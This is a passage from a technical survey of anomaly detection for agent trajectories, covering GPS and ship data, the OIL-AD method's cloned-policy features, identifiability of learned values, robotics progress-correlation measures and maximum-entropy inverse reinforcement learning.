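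*A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (2026) describes a more systematic way to choose the cell size. One criterion is the share of movements that begin and end in the same cell, which directly measures how much movement the grid hides. The method limits the cell size to between the 10th and 50th percentiles of the distance between consecutive records. The Chengdu taxis sent a record every 2 to 4 seconds, and a taxi at 30 km/h covers 17 to 33 m in that time. The method would therefore lead to cells much smaller than 200 m, unless the observer first thinned out the records. It also doesn't account for the size of the detours that the observer wants to catch, which should also limit the cell size.

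Grids also ignore the layout of the roads, as Mbuya, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos (2025) point out in *Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection*. They instead use map-matching, which assigns each GPS point to the road segment where the vehicle most likely was and produces a feasible route through the network. This distinguishes parallel streets and removes GPS noise. But if a taxi cuts across a car park, map-matching places it on a road, which can erase a departure that an observer might want to see. This loss matters less for Mbuya and colleagues because they look only for detours along roads.

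### Actions inferred from movement

Only the LunarLander data contain the actions the agent chose. The Chengdu, GeoLife and Porto data are GPS logs, which contain positions but no commands, so their actions have to be derived from successive positions. The course in an AIS record normally gives the direction in which the ship is moving, including any drift, so it is not a command either.

If the observer defines the action as the move from one state to the next, the next state always matches the action. Every transition then has probability 1 and a surprise of 0, whatever happened in the environment.

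Suppose the observer has only the positions of the three robots from the 20-step example. Normal robots now seem to have three actions: moving right with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, moving left with probability 0.045 and staying put with probability 0.1. If all the slips happened on commands to go right, the surprise per step is as follows.

| Robot | Policy, logged commands | Transition, logged commands | Policy, inferred actions | Transition, inferred actions |
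|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Changed goal | 1.23 | 0.33 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Faulty wheel | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0 |

The observer can still flag the robot with the faulty wheel, but the fault now looks like an odd choice by the controller. The observer might guess the cause here, because the controller has no command for staying put. With a stationary taxi, the observer can't tell whether the driver parked or the engine failed.

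Rounding the actions makes some transitions imperfect again, but this doesn't solve the problem. A ship on a course of 40° moves east as well as north, but the encoding records its action as north. The encoding causes this mismatch, which would occur even on a normal voyage.

Wang and colleagues describe one of their two kinds of test anomaly as a disruption of the transition probabilities, but in the Chengdu data they created it by giving the driver a 40% chance of choosing a random action at each step. An observer who infers actions from positions cannot distinguish a random choice by the agent from a random disturbance in the environment. Detecting these anomalies is therefore useful, but it does not show that a detector can recognise a fault in the environment. In their later paper on long routes, Wang and colleagues define the action as the next waypoint the agent reaches and give the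 transition to it probability 1, so a ship that a storm drives to the wrong waypoint counts as having chosen it.

A more flexible approach is to have a model learn the actions from pairs of successive observations. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified linear version of this in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, where each change is the sum of the agent's effect and outside noise. They prove that the learned actions capture the directions in which this sum varies most, if neither part is correlated with the current observation. If wind moves ships more than steering does, the "actions" will mostly describe the wind. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) reports a similar problem in learning from video, where information about outside events leaks from the next frame into the inferred action.

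Zhang and colleagues also find that actions are easier to recover when the agent behaves more randomly. Normal demonstrations make this harder because the robots nearly always go right. Training the model to predict the true action in a small labelled subset helps it focus on what the agent controls, so it is worth logging real commands where possible, even for a few trips.

### One agent or a population

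Oh and Iyengar chose 10 of the 182 GeoLife users and judged each against their own past trajectories. For Porto, they inferred a single reward function from the trips of all 442 taxi drivers.

The individual model cannot catch an agent that has always misbehaved, because the misbehaviour is part of that agent's normal record. The population model can catch such an agent if most other agents behave well, but it may miss one that suddenly adopts another agent's routine, and it may keep flagging one with an unusual but legitimate job. The choice also depends on how much data is available. GeoLife has between 28 and 400 trajectories per user, while Porto has more than a million trips in total.

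*IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) combines population data with each person's own history. It first learns a small set of daily templates from the population, such as a full-time working day or a day at home, and describes each day as a mixture of them. A neural network then predicts the mixture for a given day from that person's history, and the anomaly score measures how much the actual mixture differs from the prediction.

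To test the method, the researchers replaced one day in each person's record with another person's day or with one of the same person's days from a different context, such as a weekend day in place of a weekday. They used GeoLife and *NUMOSIM* (2024), a newer dataset that simulates 200,000 people in Los Angeles because labelling anomalies in real data on that scale is nearly impossible. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous day scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

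| Inserted day | NUMOSIM | GeoLife |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| The same person's, from a different context | 0.79 | 0.60 |

A day from another person's life is easier to detect than a person's own routine on the wrong day. It is less clear whether modelling individuals helps, since an ordinary isolation forest did about as well on NUMOSIM. The GeoLife result is based on only 70 people because Azarijoo and colleagues excluded users with sparse records. They also used a language model to guess the purpose of each stop. Their encoding includes the type and timing of each activity but not its location, so the method will not detect someone who starts going to a different workplace at the usual hours.

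### Demonstrators with several goals

Normal agents may have different legitimate goals. Suppose half of the normal robots start at the left end of the corridor and head right, while the other half start at the right end and head left. A policy fitted to these trajectories that depends only on the cell will give left and right equal probability everywhere. Every command then has a surprise of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a robot that moves back and forth looks as normal as one that goes straight to its destination.

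Including the origin in the state solves this problem because it reveals where each robot is going, but it doesn't help with ships that leave the same port for different destinations. In that case, the observer can learn one policy per goal and judge each agent by the policy that fits best. If normal robots command a move toward their goal with probability 0.95, the dithering robot has a surprise of about 1.52 per step under either policy, compared with 0.20 for a typical normal robot.

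Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that multiple goals make detection harder. On detours and other changes of policy, their detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 99.8% for LunarLander, which has a single goal. It scored 80.4% for Chengdu, where they limited trips to three destinations, and 39.6% for AIS, where they set no limit. However, the ships moved more freely than the taxis and the AIS training set was smaller, so the number of goals may not be the main reason for the lower scores. For their later paper, they sorted the voyages by destination port and kept only Chengdu trips that ended in one of four busy areas. This makes normal behaviour easier to model, but a detector trained on these trips has no basis for judging a trip to anywhere else.

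When the number of goals is unknown, the observer can group the trajectories by behaviour. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) do this in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They train a network to place two slightly altered versions of the same trajectory close together and different trajectories far apart. They then link each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, look for clusters in the resulting graph and infer one reward function per cluster. In their tests, this worked better than an existing method that needs the number of goals in advance, which they ran assuming 3, 6 and 12 goals. For anomaly detection, somebody still has to inspect the clusters, because fraudulent drivers could form their own cluster and be mistaken for drivers with another legitimate goal.

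An agent may also change goals partway through a trajectory, as when a robot makes a delivery and then returns to its charger. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) handles this by using the context to weight the goals separately at each step. These weights need to be restrictive, because if the observer could pick whichever goal best explained each step after the fact, the dithering robot would appear to switch goals constantly and pursue each one perfectly, with a surprise of only 0.05 per step.

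### How many trajectories

Wang and colleagues trained on 6,023 trajectories for Chengdu, 1,291 for AIS and 8,000 for LunarLander. LunarLander, the simplest problem, had the most data because a simulator can produce as many landings as needed, while AIS, the hardest, had the least. If one normal voyage in 1,000 follows a particular route, a random sample of 1,291 voyages has a 27% chance of missing it, compared with 0.2% for a sample of 6,023. If the route is missing from the training data, the detector may raise a false alarm whenever a ship takes it.

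Anyone repeating the work on real data will also have to reconstruct some of the preparation, because Wang and colleagues' code repository describes all three datasets but gives training and evaluation commands only for LunarLander.

### Anomalies in the normal set

So far we have assumed that the normal demonstrations contain no anomalies. Oh and Iyengar suggest that their method can tolerate a small share of anomalies in the training data because it is Bayesian and estimates a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Their experiments don't establish this, because they set the share of anomalies in the test data at 5% or 10% but never varied the share in the training data.

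The method approximates the distribution by training each of a network's 10 outputs on a different random resample of the data. Resampling does little to remove anomalies. If 4 of a user's 400 trajectories are anomalous, a resample of the same size has less than a 2% chance of leaving out all four.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, varied the contamination of the training data, although they used sensor readings from a water-treatment plant instead of trajectories. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings plus recorded attacks equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal data. With randomly chosen attacks at 1%, the F1 score of local outlier factor, which compares each point with its nearest neighbours, fell from 0.88 to 0.40. The score of a neural network that reconstructs sequences fell from 0.88 to 0.44. The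 isolation forest's score did not fall at any level, but it was only 0.73 without contamination.

These figures may overstate the danger for methods based on neighbours. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so an attack reading in the training set could come from moments before or after one in the test set. But the test was lenient in resetting each detector's alarm threshold with clean, labelled examples, which our observer does not have. The result for the isolation forest is only partly reassuring for Wang and colleagues' detector, which uses one as its boundary model, because contaminated trajectories would also affect the neural network that supplies the forest's features.

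Contamination most weakens a detector's ability to catch anomalies like those already in the training set. In *IMPACT* (2026), detectors trained on data with 2% to 10% contamination learned to classify test anomalies as normal when they resembled the contaminating ones. If the normal demonstrations include a few patrolling robots, the observer may still catch a robot with a faulty wheel but miss the next patroller. Independent faults may contaminate only a few recordings, but the share could be much higher if agents copy one another's misbehaviour.

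*RoCA* (2025) groups the methods for training on contaminated data into three families. One allows some training examples to fall outside the normal boundary. Another trains a model, discards the examples that fit worst and trains again. The third keeps the suspicious examples and treats them as anomalies during training. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) instead corrects the detector after training.

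Discarding the worst-fitting examples is simple, but it can miss anomalies. Large neural networks easily memorise anomalies in their training data, as *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out, and a memorised anomaly fits well enough to be kept. The method can also remove rare but legitimate behaviour that fits badly. Someone who knows the agents' work should therefore review the discarded trajectories. A few odd night-time taxi trips, for example, could be a late shift or repeated fraud.

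## Scoring actions and progress with a cloned policy

OIL-AD, a method by Wang and colleagues, summarises an agent's behaviour with two numbers, one based on Q-values and the other on how state values rise along a normal run. It obtains substitutes for both kinds of value by imitating the normal agents.

### Training the network

OIL-AD starts with behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. The model is a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, so its prediction can also depend on how the agent reached that state. The networks have only one to three layers, and Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on an Apple M1 computer.

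For each state, the network outputs one number q(s, a) per action. A softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)) / Σ exp(q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Wang and colleagues read the numbers before the softmax as Q-values. They then define the state value as the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) q(s, a).

Suppose the network outputs 2 for right and −1 for left. The probability of right is then e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or 0.953, and the state value is 0.953 × 2 − 0.047 × 1, or 1.86.

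The first stage of training minimises the action loss, which is the cross-entropy minus α times the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The cross-entropy is the average surprise of the actions that normal agents took, so reducing it makes the network assign those actions higher probabilities. The entropy is highest when the network assigns every action the same probability. Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of it to penalise overconfidence and so prevent overfitting. They set α to 0.1 for LunarLander, 0.05 for the Chengdu taxis and 0 for the ships.

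The entropy term matters most for actions that normal agents never take. Cross-entropy alone would keep lowering the Q-value of such an action throughout training. With the entropy term, the loss is lowest when the action's Q-value is about 1/α below the best one, a gap of 10 for LunarLander and 20 for Chengdu. For the ships, the loss doesn't limit this gap, so how bad an unseen action looks depends partly on when training stops.

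The second stage, usually the second half of training, adds a monotonicity loss. For each normal trajectory, Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of the network's state values matches the order of the time steps. The correlation is 1 if the values rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step. Training raises this correlation while continuing to minimise the action loss. Wang and colleagues use a differentiable version of the correlation because ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gives the network no gradient to train on.

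The network's output should rise only when the agent behaves normally, so the time step is deliberately left out of its inputs. Time advances in the same way for normal and anomalous agents, and a network that merely counted steps would produce rising values for both.

### When true state values rise

The monotonicity loss assumes that state values rise along a normal trajectory, and Wang and colleagues prove a condition under which the true values do. If nothing is random, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

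v(s_t) = r_{t+1} + γ v(s_{t+1}).

Subtracting v(s_{t+1}) from both sides shows that the value does not fall from one step to the next exactly when

r_{t+1} ≤ (1 − γ) v(s_{t+1}).

The next reward must not exceed (1 − γ) times the value of the next state. A constant reward of (1 − γ)v per step, received forever, has a total discounted value of v, so the condition compares the next reward with a typical later one. Values rise as long as the larger rewards are still to come.

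Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches its destination, and γ is 0.9. The second column below shows its values over the last five steps. The third column shows the values for a robot that instead receives a reward of 1 at each step until the episode ends.

| Steps remaining | Cost of 1 per step | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.10 | 4.10 |
| 4 | −3.44 | 3.44 |
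| 3 | −2.71 | 2.71 |
| 2 | −1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

With five steps to go, the first robot satisfies the condition, because −1 is less than 0.1 × −3.44. Wang and colleagues show that the condition holds whenever an agent receives the same negative reward at every step until it reaches its goal, as in most tasks that require getting somewhere quickly. The second robot violates the condition, because 1 is greater than 0.1 × 3.44. Its values fall at every step, so their rank correlation with time is −1, and a normal agent would look as anomalous as possible even when scored with its true values.

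Rewards like this are common. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page describes a standard exercise in which a controller earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, for up to 500 steps. With γ = 0.9, the value for a controller that never drops the pole never rises. It stays very close to 10 for most of the run, then declines to 1 at the limit.

Values can also fall after an agent collects a large reward partway through a trajectory. Suppose the corridor robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel to cell 3 and then 1 for reaching its charger in cell 5. Its values in cells 1 to 4 are 9.73, 10.81, 0.90 and 1.00, and their rank correlation with time is −0.6, even though the robot acted correctly throughout.

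These cases don't necessarily cause false alarms, because OIL-AD never uses the true values. Its training pushes the learned values upward along normal trajectories whatever the reward is, and this can succeed if the states change in a consistent way over time. The parcel robot always visits cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, so a network can easily assign them rising values. But those values would be poor estimates of the robot's expected reward.

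### Two features of a trajectory

After training, OIL-AD scores a new trajectory on two features, action optimality and sequential association. Action optimality is the negative of the area between the curve of the highest Q-value available at each step and the curve of the Q-value of the action the agent chose. It is 0 if the agent always chose the action with the highest Q-value and negative otherwise. Sequential association is the rank correlation between the state values and time. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is ideal.

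Suppose a robot in a longer corridor starts in cell 1 and commands right, right, left, left, right. On a good floor, it issues these commands in cells 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. If the Q-values were 2 for right and −1 for left in every cell, the state value would be 1.86 everywhere, with no ordering to correlate with time. The monotonicity loss encourages the network to give the cells different values. For example, the network could add 1 to both Q-values for each cell further right, which produces the following scores.

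| Step | Cell | Command | Gap below best Q-value | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Right | 0 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 2 | Right | 0 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 3 | Left | 3 | 3.86 |
| 4 | 2 | Left | 3 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1 | Right | 0 | 1.86 |

If we treat the area as the sum of the gaps, action optimality is −6. The state values rise and then fall symmetrically, so sequential association is 0. A normal robot that commands right five times has an action optimality of 0 and a sequential association of 1.

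Action optimality is closely related to the policy surprise that separates changed goals from changed environments. A gap of 3 between the Q-values for right and left means that normal robots choose right about 20 times as often as left. The five commands have a total policy surprise of 6.24, which is 6 more than the 0.24 that the most probable command at every step would have given.

The two measures differ when normal agents choose different actions in the same situation. If half of all normal taxis turn left at a junction and half turn right, either turn has a surprise of 0.69 but a gap of 0, so action optimality doesn't penalise a driver for taking either one. However, its maximum of 0 makes it insensitive to unusually consistent behaviour. For example, a robot that has stopped backing up for pedestrians gets a perfect score.

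Sequential association adds information about order. If the robot commands right three times and then left twice, it visits cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3. Action optimality is still −6, but sequential association is 0.82. The robot has made more progress by the end, which changes sequential association but not action optimality.

Slips can reduce sequential association without affecting action optimality. Suppose the robot commands right five times but slips twice in cell 2, so it issues the commands in cells 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Every command was the best available, so action optimality is 0. The three commands in cell 2 have tied values, which reduce sequential association to 0.89.

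| Run | Action optimality | Sequential association |
|---|---|---|
| Five right commands, no slips | 0 | 1 |
| Right, right, left, left, right | −6 | 0 |
| Five right commands, two slips | 0 | 0.89 |
| Five right commands on a conveyor that carries the robot backwards | 0 | −1 |

The two features could therefore hint at the cause of an anomaly. Low action optimality would suggest that the agent's choices had changed, while low sequential association alongside normal action optimality would suggest that the environment had changed. This inference is untested. Wang and colleagues pass both features to an isolation forest, which identifies the region of normal behavior and produces a single alarm, and they don't examine whether the features separate the two causes.

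There are several reasons to be cautious about this inference. Occasional slips reduce sequential association only slightly, and the correlation is undefined for a robot that never leaves its cell, because its values are constant. The network can take earlier states into account, so an odd sequence of positions might also change its Q-values for the current state. The inference also depends on logged commands. If the observer infers actions from movement instead, a slip lowers action optimality as well.

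### What the learned values mean

In the worked example, adding the same number to both Q-values in a cell changed the state value but not the probabilities of the two commands. This holds for any softmax policy, because the added constant cancels between the numerator and denominator. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) notes that such a policy depends on its inputs only through their differences across actions. So an observer could know the normal policy exactly and still not know whether cell 4 has a higher value than cell 1.

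Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose actions by a softmax over their Q-values, in an environment whose transition model the observer knows. They prove that the policy alone does not constrain the state values. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any set of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. For example, a corridor with four cells and two commands has eight unknown rewards, one for each command in each cell. The policy supplies one independent probability per cell, which leaves four unknowns, corresponding to the four state values.

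One reward function that fits the normal demonstrations sets the reward for each command to the logarithm of its probability. Van der Laan and colleagues show that every state then has a value of 0. The demonstrations are therefore equally compatible with a corridor where all cells have the same value and one where values rise to the right.

The demonstrations determine the gaps between action values within a state, so OIL-AD's action-optimality feature is based on data wherever there are enough demonstrations. Its other feature depends on differences in value between states, which the action loss leaves undetermined. The monotonicity loss sets these differences by assuming that normal agents make steady progress. The learned state value is best understood as a measure of progress, meaning how late in a normal run a state tends to occur. It ranks states in the same order as expected reward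 in a task with a fixed penalty per step, but not for the robot with the parcel.

The separation also lets a sufficiently flexible network satisfy the monotonicity loss by adjusting only the constants, so learning to track progress doesn't have to make its action predictions worse.

The scale of the Q-values is also uncertain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that choices reveal rewards only relative to the noise in the agent's decisions. Action optimality therefore can't distinguish an agent with weaker preferences from a less careful one.

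Other methods that learn Q-values from demonstrations have the same ambiguity. IQ-Learn trains a single Q-function that represents both the policy and the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the main part of IQ-Learn's objective unchanged. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Q-values derived from the log-ratio of two policies. The log-ratio gives only differences between actions, so recovering absolute Q-values requires a baseline for each state that satisfies the Bellman equation, which links each state's value to the next reward and the next state's value.

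Some newer methods add the missing information. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses absorbing states, which an agent never leaves after entering. If such a state has a known value of 0, the values of other states can be calibrated against it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts with a cloned policy, as OIL-AD does, then imposes a normalisation on the reward and estimates values from the recorded transitions.

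Wang and colleagues write in their conference abstract that recovering the true state values is not feasible without the transition probabilities or access to the environment. That seems too strong, since the recordings contain samples of the transitions. Choosing the normalisation is harder. An economist may have good reason to assign zero reward to an option such as buying nothing, but an observer who knows nothing about the robot's reward has no comparable reason to pick a reference command.

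Even the gaps between actions' Q-values are unreliable where normal agents never go. If a robot leaves the corridor and enters a storeroom, the network has to extrapolate, and it may assign a high Q-value to whatever the robot does there. The cloned policy's outputs in the storeroom might expose the robot or might make it look normal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the compounding errors of behavioural cloning, in which small mistakes lead the cloned policy into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones, could even help to reveal anomalies. This argument is unconvincing because the cloned policy never acts in OIL-AD, so its mistakes cannot compound.

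### Evidence from Taxi and the ablation

Wang and colleagues compared their learned values with true ones in Taxi, a small simulated grid world in which a cab picks up a passenger and drops them off at one of four locations. They estimated the true value of each state by averaging, over many runs, the total discounted reward that followed the first visit to it. This calculation needs the reward signal, which OIL-AD did not have during training.

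| Runs | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agents | 0.945 | 0.997 |
| Anomalous agents | 0.745 | 0.708 |

The anomalous agents took six random actions per run, about 31% of the average run length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the learned values contain enough information to represent the agents' goal.

Taxi is a favourable choice for this test. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives a reward of −1 for each step and +20 for delivering the passenger, so the true values rise throughout an efficient trip. OIL-AD's training makes the learned values rise too, which almost guarantees a rank correlation close to 1 for experts. Within a single expert run, the step number alone would have a rank correlation of 1 with the true values.

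The result for anomalous agents is more informative, because the network had not trained on such runs and random actions can take the cab to states of lower value. But these agents still chose good actions about two-thirds of the time and made progress overall. A step counter would probably have a positive correlation here too, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 0.708 correlation reflects what the network learned about the task. A stricter test would use an environment where the true values stay level or fall, such as the pole-balancing exercise. OIL-AD would still be trained to produce rising values, so its values should disagree with the true ones.

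Stronger support for the method comes from an ablation in which Wang and colleagues trained the network on each loss separately and left the rest of the detector unchanged. The scores below are F1 scores in per cent. Policy anomalies are detours or, in LunarLander, landings by poorly trained agents. Perturbed anomalies come from random actions or noise.

| Dataset | Anomaly | Action loss only | Monotonicity loss only | Both |
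|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Policy | 87.0 | 14.9 | 99.8 |
| LunarLander | Perturbed | 66.2 | 27.7 | 98.0 |
| Chengdu | Policy | 66.2 | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| Chengdu | Perturbed | 53.6 | 41.5 | 80.4 |
| AIS | Policy | about 31 | 40.4 | 39.6 |
| AIS | Perturbed | 41.7 | 11.3 | 45.5 |
| Average | | 57.6 | 35.9 | 74.0 |

Using both losses raises the average by 16.4 points over the action loss alone, which fits the analysis of what each loss determines. Sequential association is close to arbitrary without the monotonicity loss, because nothing else trains the network to put the states in a useful order. Removing the action loss makes action optimality arbitrary, since nothing in training then identifies the normal actions.

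The monotonicity loss does best on detours. For the Chengdu taxis it scores 79.4 alone, 1 point less than with both losses, and for the ships it scores slightly higher alone than in combination. A detour leaves the normal route for a sustained period, which interrupts progress even if each turn is plausible. The action loss is more useful for random actions and noise, where the agent usually keeps heading for its destination but makes scattered mistakes.

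The ablation shows that a learned index of progress helps with detection, but not that the index resembles expected reward. It also removed losses while keeping both features in the detector, so a feature left arbitrary without its loss may have made the isolation forest less accurate. Some of the apparent benefit of combining the losses could come from eliminating this interference, and testing the detector with only one feature would have shown how much.

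### The same measure in robotics

Robotics researchers independently began judging demonstrations by the correlation between predicted value and time. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, call this Value-Order Correlation. They use a general-purpose vision-language model to estimate what percentage of a task is complete in each frame of a video, instead of training a value function on normal trajectories. They then check whether the estimates rise in the order the frames occurred.

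They found that when the model received the frames in order, it produced steadily rising percentages for almost any video, including failed attempts, so successes and failures had similar correlations. Shuffling the frames forced the model to use the content of each image. With shuffling, a rule that labelled a run a failure if its correlation was below 0.5 was right 71% of the time on simulated two-armed tasks, where the robot succeeded about half the time. Accuracy rose to 75% when the model was first given one example. This is direct evidence that a feature like sequential association can identify failed runs, although the error rate is high for an alarm.

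A robot can behave well and still get a low correlation. Ma and colleagues ranked public collections of robot data by their average correlation. Collections with fixed cameras and human operators, such as RT-1 (0.74), scored well, while RoboNet, which contains a lot of undirected exploration, scored −0.85. But DROID, a large set of household recordings, scored −0.01, and many of its low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or objects that blocked the view. On 250 difficult tasks with human operators, the median was 0.12, or 0.37 when the value model was given one example. Because the model gave competent demonstrations low scores, an observer who relied on them would raise many false alarms.

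High correlations can also be misleading. *OpenGVL* (2025), which uses the measure to select training data, describes a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good data. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) reports tests on reversed videos, in which progress should appear to fall, to find models that score well without recognising what happens in the video. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.91 on the original videos but only 0.44 on the reversed ones.

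Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, play each successful run forwards and then backwards as one video. They average the correlation of the model's predictions with rising progress in the first half and with falling progress in the second. A model that only tracks elapsed time scores 1 on the ordinary test and 0 on this one. They also test long runs in which similar-looking states recur after the robot has done more of the task.

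| Model | Ordinary run | Forwards then backwards | Recurring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

TOPReward seems to rely heavily on elapsed time, which would also explain its good score on recurring states. RoboMeter detects when progress reverses but can't distinguish an early visit to a state from a later one. GPT-6.1 Sol was instructed to track completed work and revise its estimate when progress reversed, and it did well on all three tests, so one model can both detect reversals and distinguish repeated visits to a state.

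The reversal test would suit OIL-AD because it needs no anomalous data. The network takes only states as input, so an observer can feed it normal trajectories in reverse order and recalculate sequential association. If the score stays high, the network is probably counting steps. It doesn't receive the time as an input, but a transformer may still be able to count steps if it has information about how many states came before. The test works best with grid positions. In a reversed LunarLander run, the spacecraft would climb while its recorded velocity pointed down, and the network's response to such impossible motion might reveal little.

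A value function can also miss small mistakes, even if it scores almost perfectly on clean runs. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied demonstrations in which a human operator fumbles and then corrects the error. A good value function should fall at the fumble and recover afterwards. RoboMeter's values had a 0.994 correlation with time on clean runs, but they ranked the state before a mistake above the state in which the correction began in only about 9% of comparisons.

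Qin and colleagues improved the figure to 74% by marking the moments when corrections started and training the model to give those moments lower values than the periods before and after. They left the surrounding frames out of the training that made values rise with time, and the correlation on clean runs was still 0.987. The ordinary correlation can penalise a model for correctly predicting a drop during a mistake, so *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) compares predictions with reference values that take errors into account.

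OIL-AD applies its monotonicity loss to entire normal trajectories. If a normal robot takes a wrong turn and comes back, the loss pushes the values up throughout the wrong turn, which could teach the network to treat similar turns as progress. In Wang and colleagues' problem, the observer has no labelled anomalies but could still mark minor corrections in the normal demonstrations and exclude them from the loss. This would take some manual work, although Qin and colleagues needed only 30 annotated trajectories per task.

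### Recurring states and tasks without an end

Expecting the value to rise makes the most sense when a journey has one destination. Suppose normal robots carry parcels from cell 1 to cell 3 and then return for the next one. They visit cells 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, as the anomalous robot does in the worked example. If the value depends only on the current cell, each normal round trip has a sequential association of 0. The correlation is 1 over a stretch of the outward trip and −1 over a stretch of the return trip.

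OIL-AD would not necessarily raise false alarms, since it learns the normal region from these same trips. But that region would cover almost the whole range of sequential association, so the feature could detect very little. Detection would depend mostly on action optimality, which would also be less effective if the state did not include whether the robot was carrying a parcel, because both commands would then look normal in cell 2.

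The observer can often fix this by changing what the state includes. Adding a marker for whether the robot has a parcel turns the outward and return visits to cell 2 into different states, which can have different values. Splitting the recordings wherever the robot turns round has a similar effect. The transformer might also use the preceding states to tell the two visits apart without these changes, but the results for RoboMeter suggest that a model does not automatically learn to do this.

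These remedies do not work for tasks with no end point, such as balancing a pole, patrolling a building or keeping a room at a constant temperature. A patrol looks much the same in its third hour as in its first, and each recording starts and ends at an arbitrary point, so the network can make its values rise during a recording only by counting steps or by picking up an irrelevant trend, such as a draining battery. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their measure. They consider it most suitable for tasks whose frames have a unique order, and say it may fail on tasks such as wiping and stirring.

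For repetitive work, an observer could drop the monotonicity loss and rely on action optimality, which makes no assumption about progress. The ablation suggests that this might greatly reduce accuracy on detours, but a patrol has no shortest route to detour from. If the work consists of short cycles with a clear beginning and end, such as wiping a table from left to right, the observer could instead measure progress within each cycle. The learned value would then show how far the agent was through the cycle, and a robot that kept abandoning its cycles halfway would again stand out.

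## Scoring behaviour with an inferred reward

A cloned policy is least reliable where normal agents have not been, such as in a storeroom off the robot's corridor. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the normal demonstrations, and that function may still apply there. If normal robots seem to be rewarded for reaching the right-hand end and saving battery, an observer with a map can work out how well any route through the storeroom does both.

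*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used this idea to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. It described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and learned a reward weight for each feature. Because the weights apply to kinds of road, the model can also evaluate a street that none of the drivers used. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The gain was modest, and the results are not broken down for unfamiliar streets, where an inferred reward should help most.

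### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues assume that agents prefer trajectories with more reward but do not always choose the best one. In a predictable environment, the probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the sum of its rewards and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Many distributions over trajectories would match the average features of the demonstrations. This one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

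Suppose the robot issues two commands and earns a reward of 1 for each right and 0 for each left. The total reward is 2 for two rights, 1 for either mixed order and 0 for two lefts. The exponentials of these totals are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 13.83 and the sequences have probabilities 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Training adjusts the rewards until the model's predictions match the demonstrations. Here the model predicts a right command on 73% of steps. If normal robots command right on 95% of steps, training raises the reward for right.

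Z is hard to compute because two commands can form more than a million sequences over 20 steps, and slips multiply the number of possible trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end of the trip and storing one running sum for each state. This requires knowing where every action leads. A road map provides that for taxis, but the corridor observer has no transition model. When outcomes are random, they also weight each trajectory by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

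Scoring whole trajectories avoids a bias in a simpler model that sets each action's probability from its optimal Q-value. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The simpler model gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, so a detector using it would give those two higher anomaly scores only because they share a road.

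### Oh and Iyengar's detector

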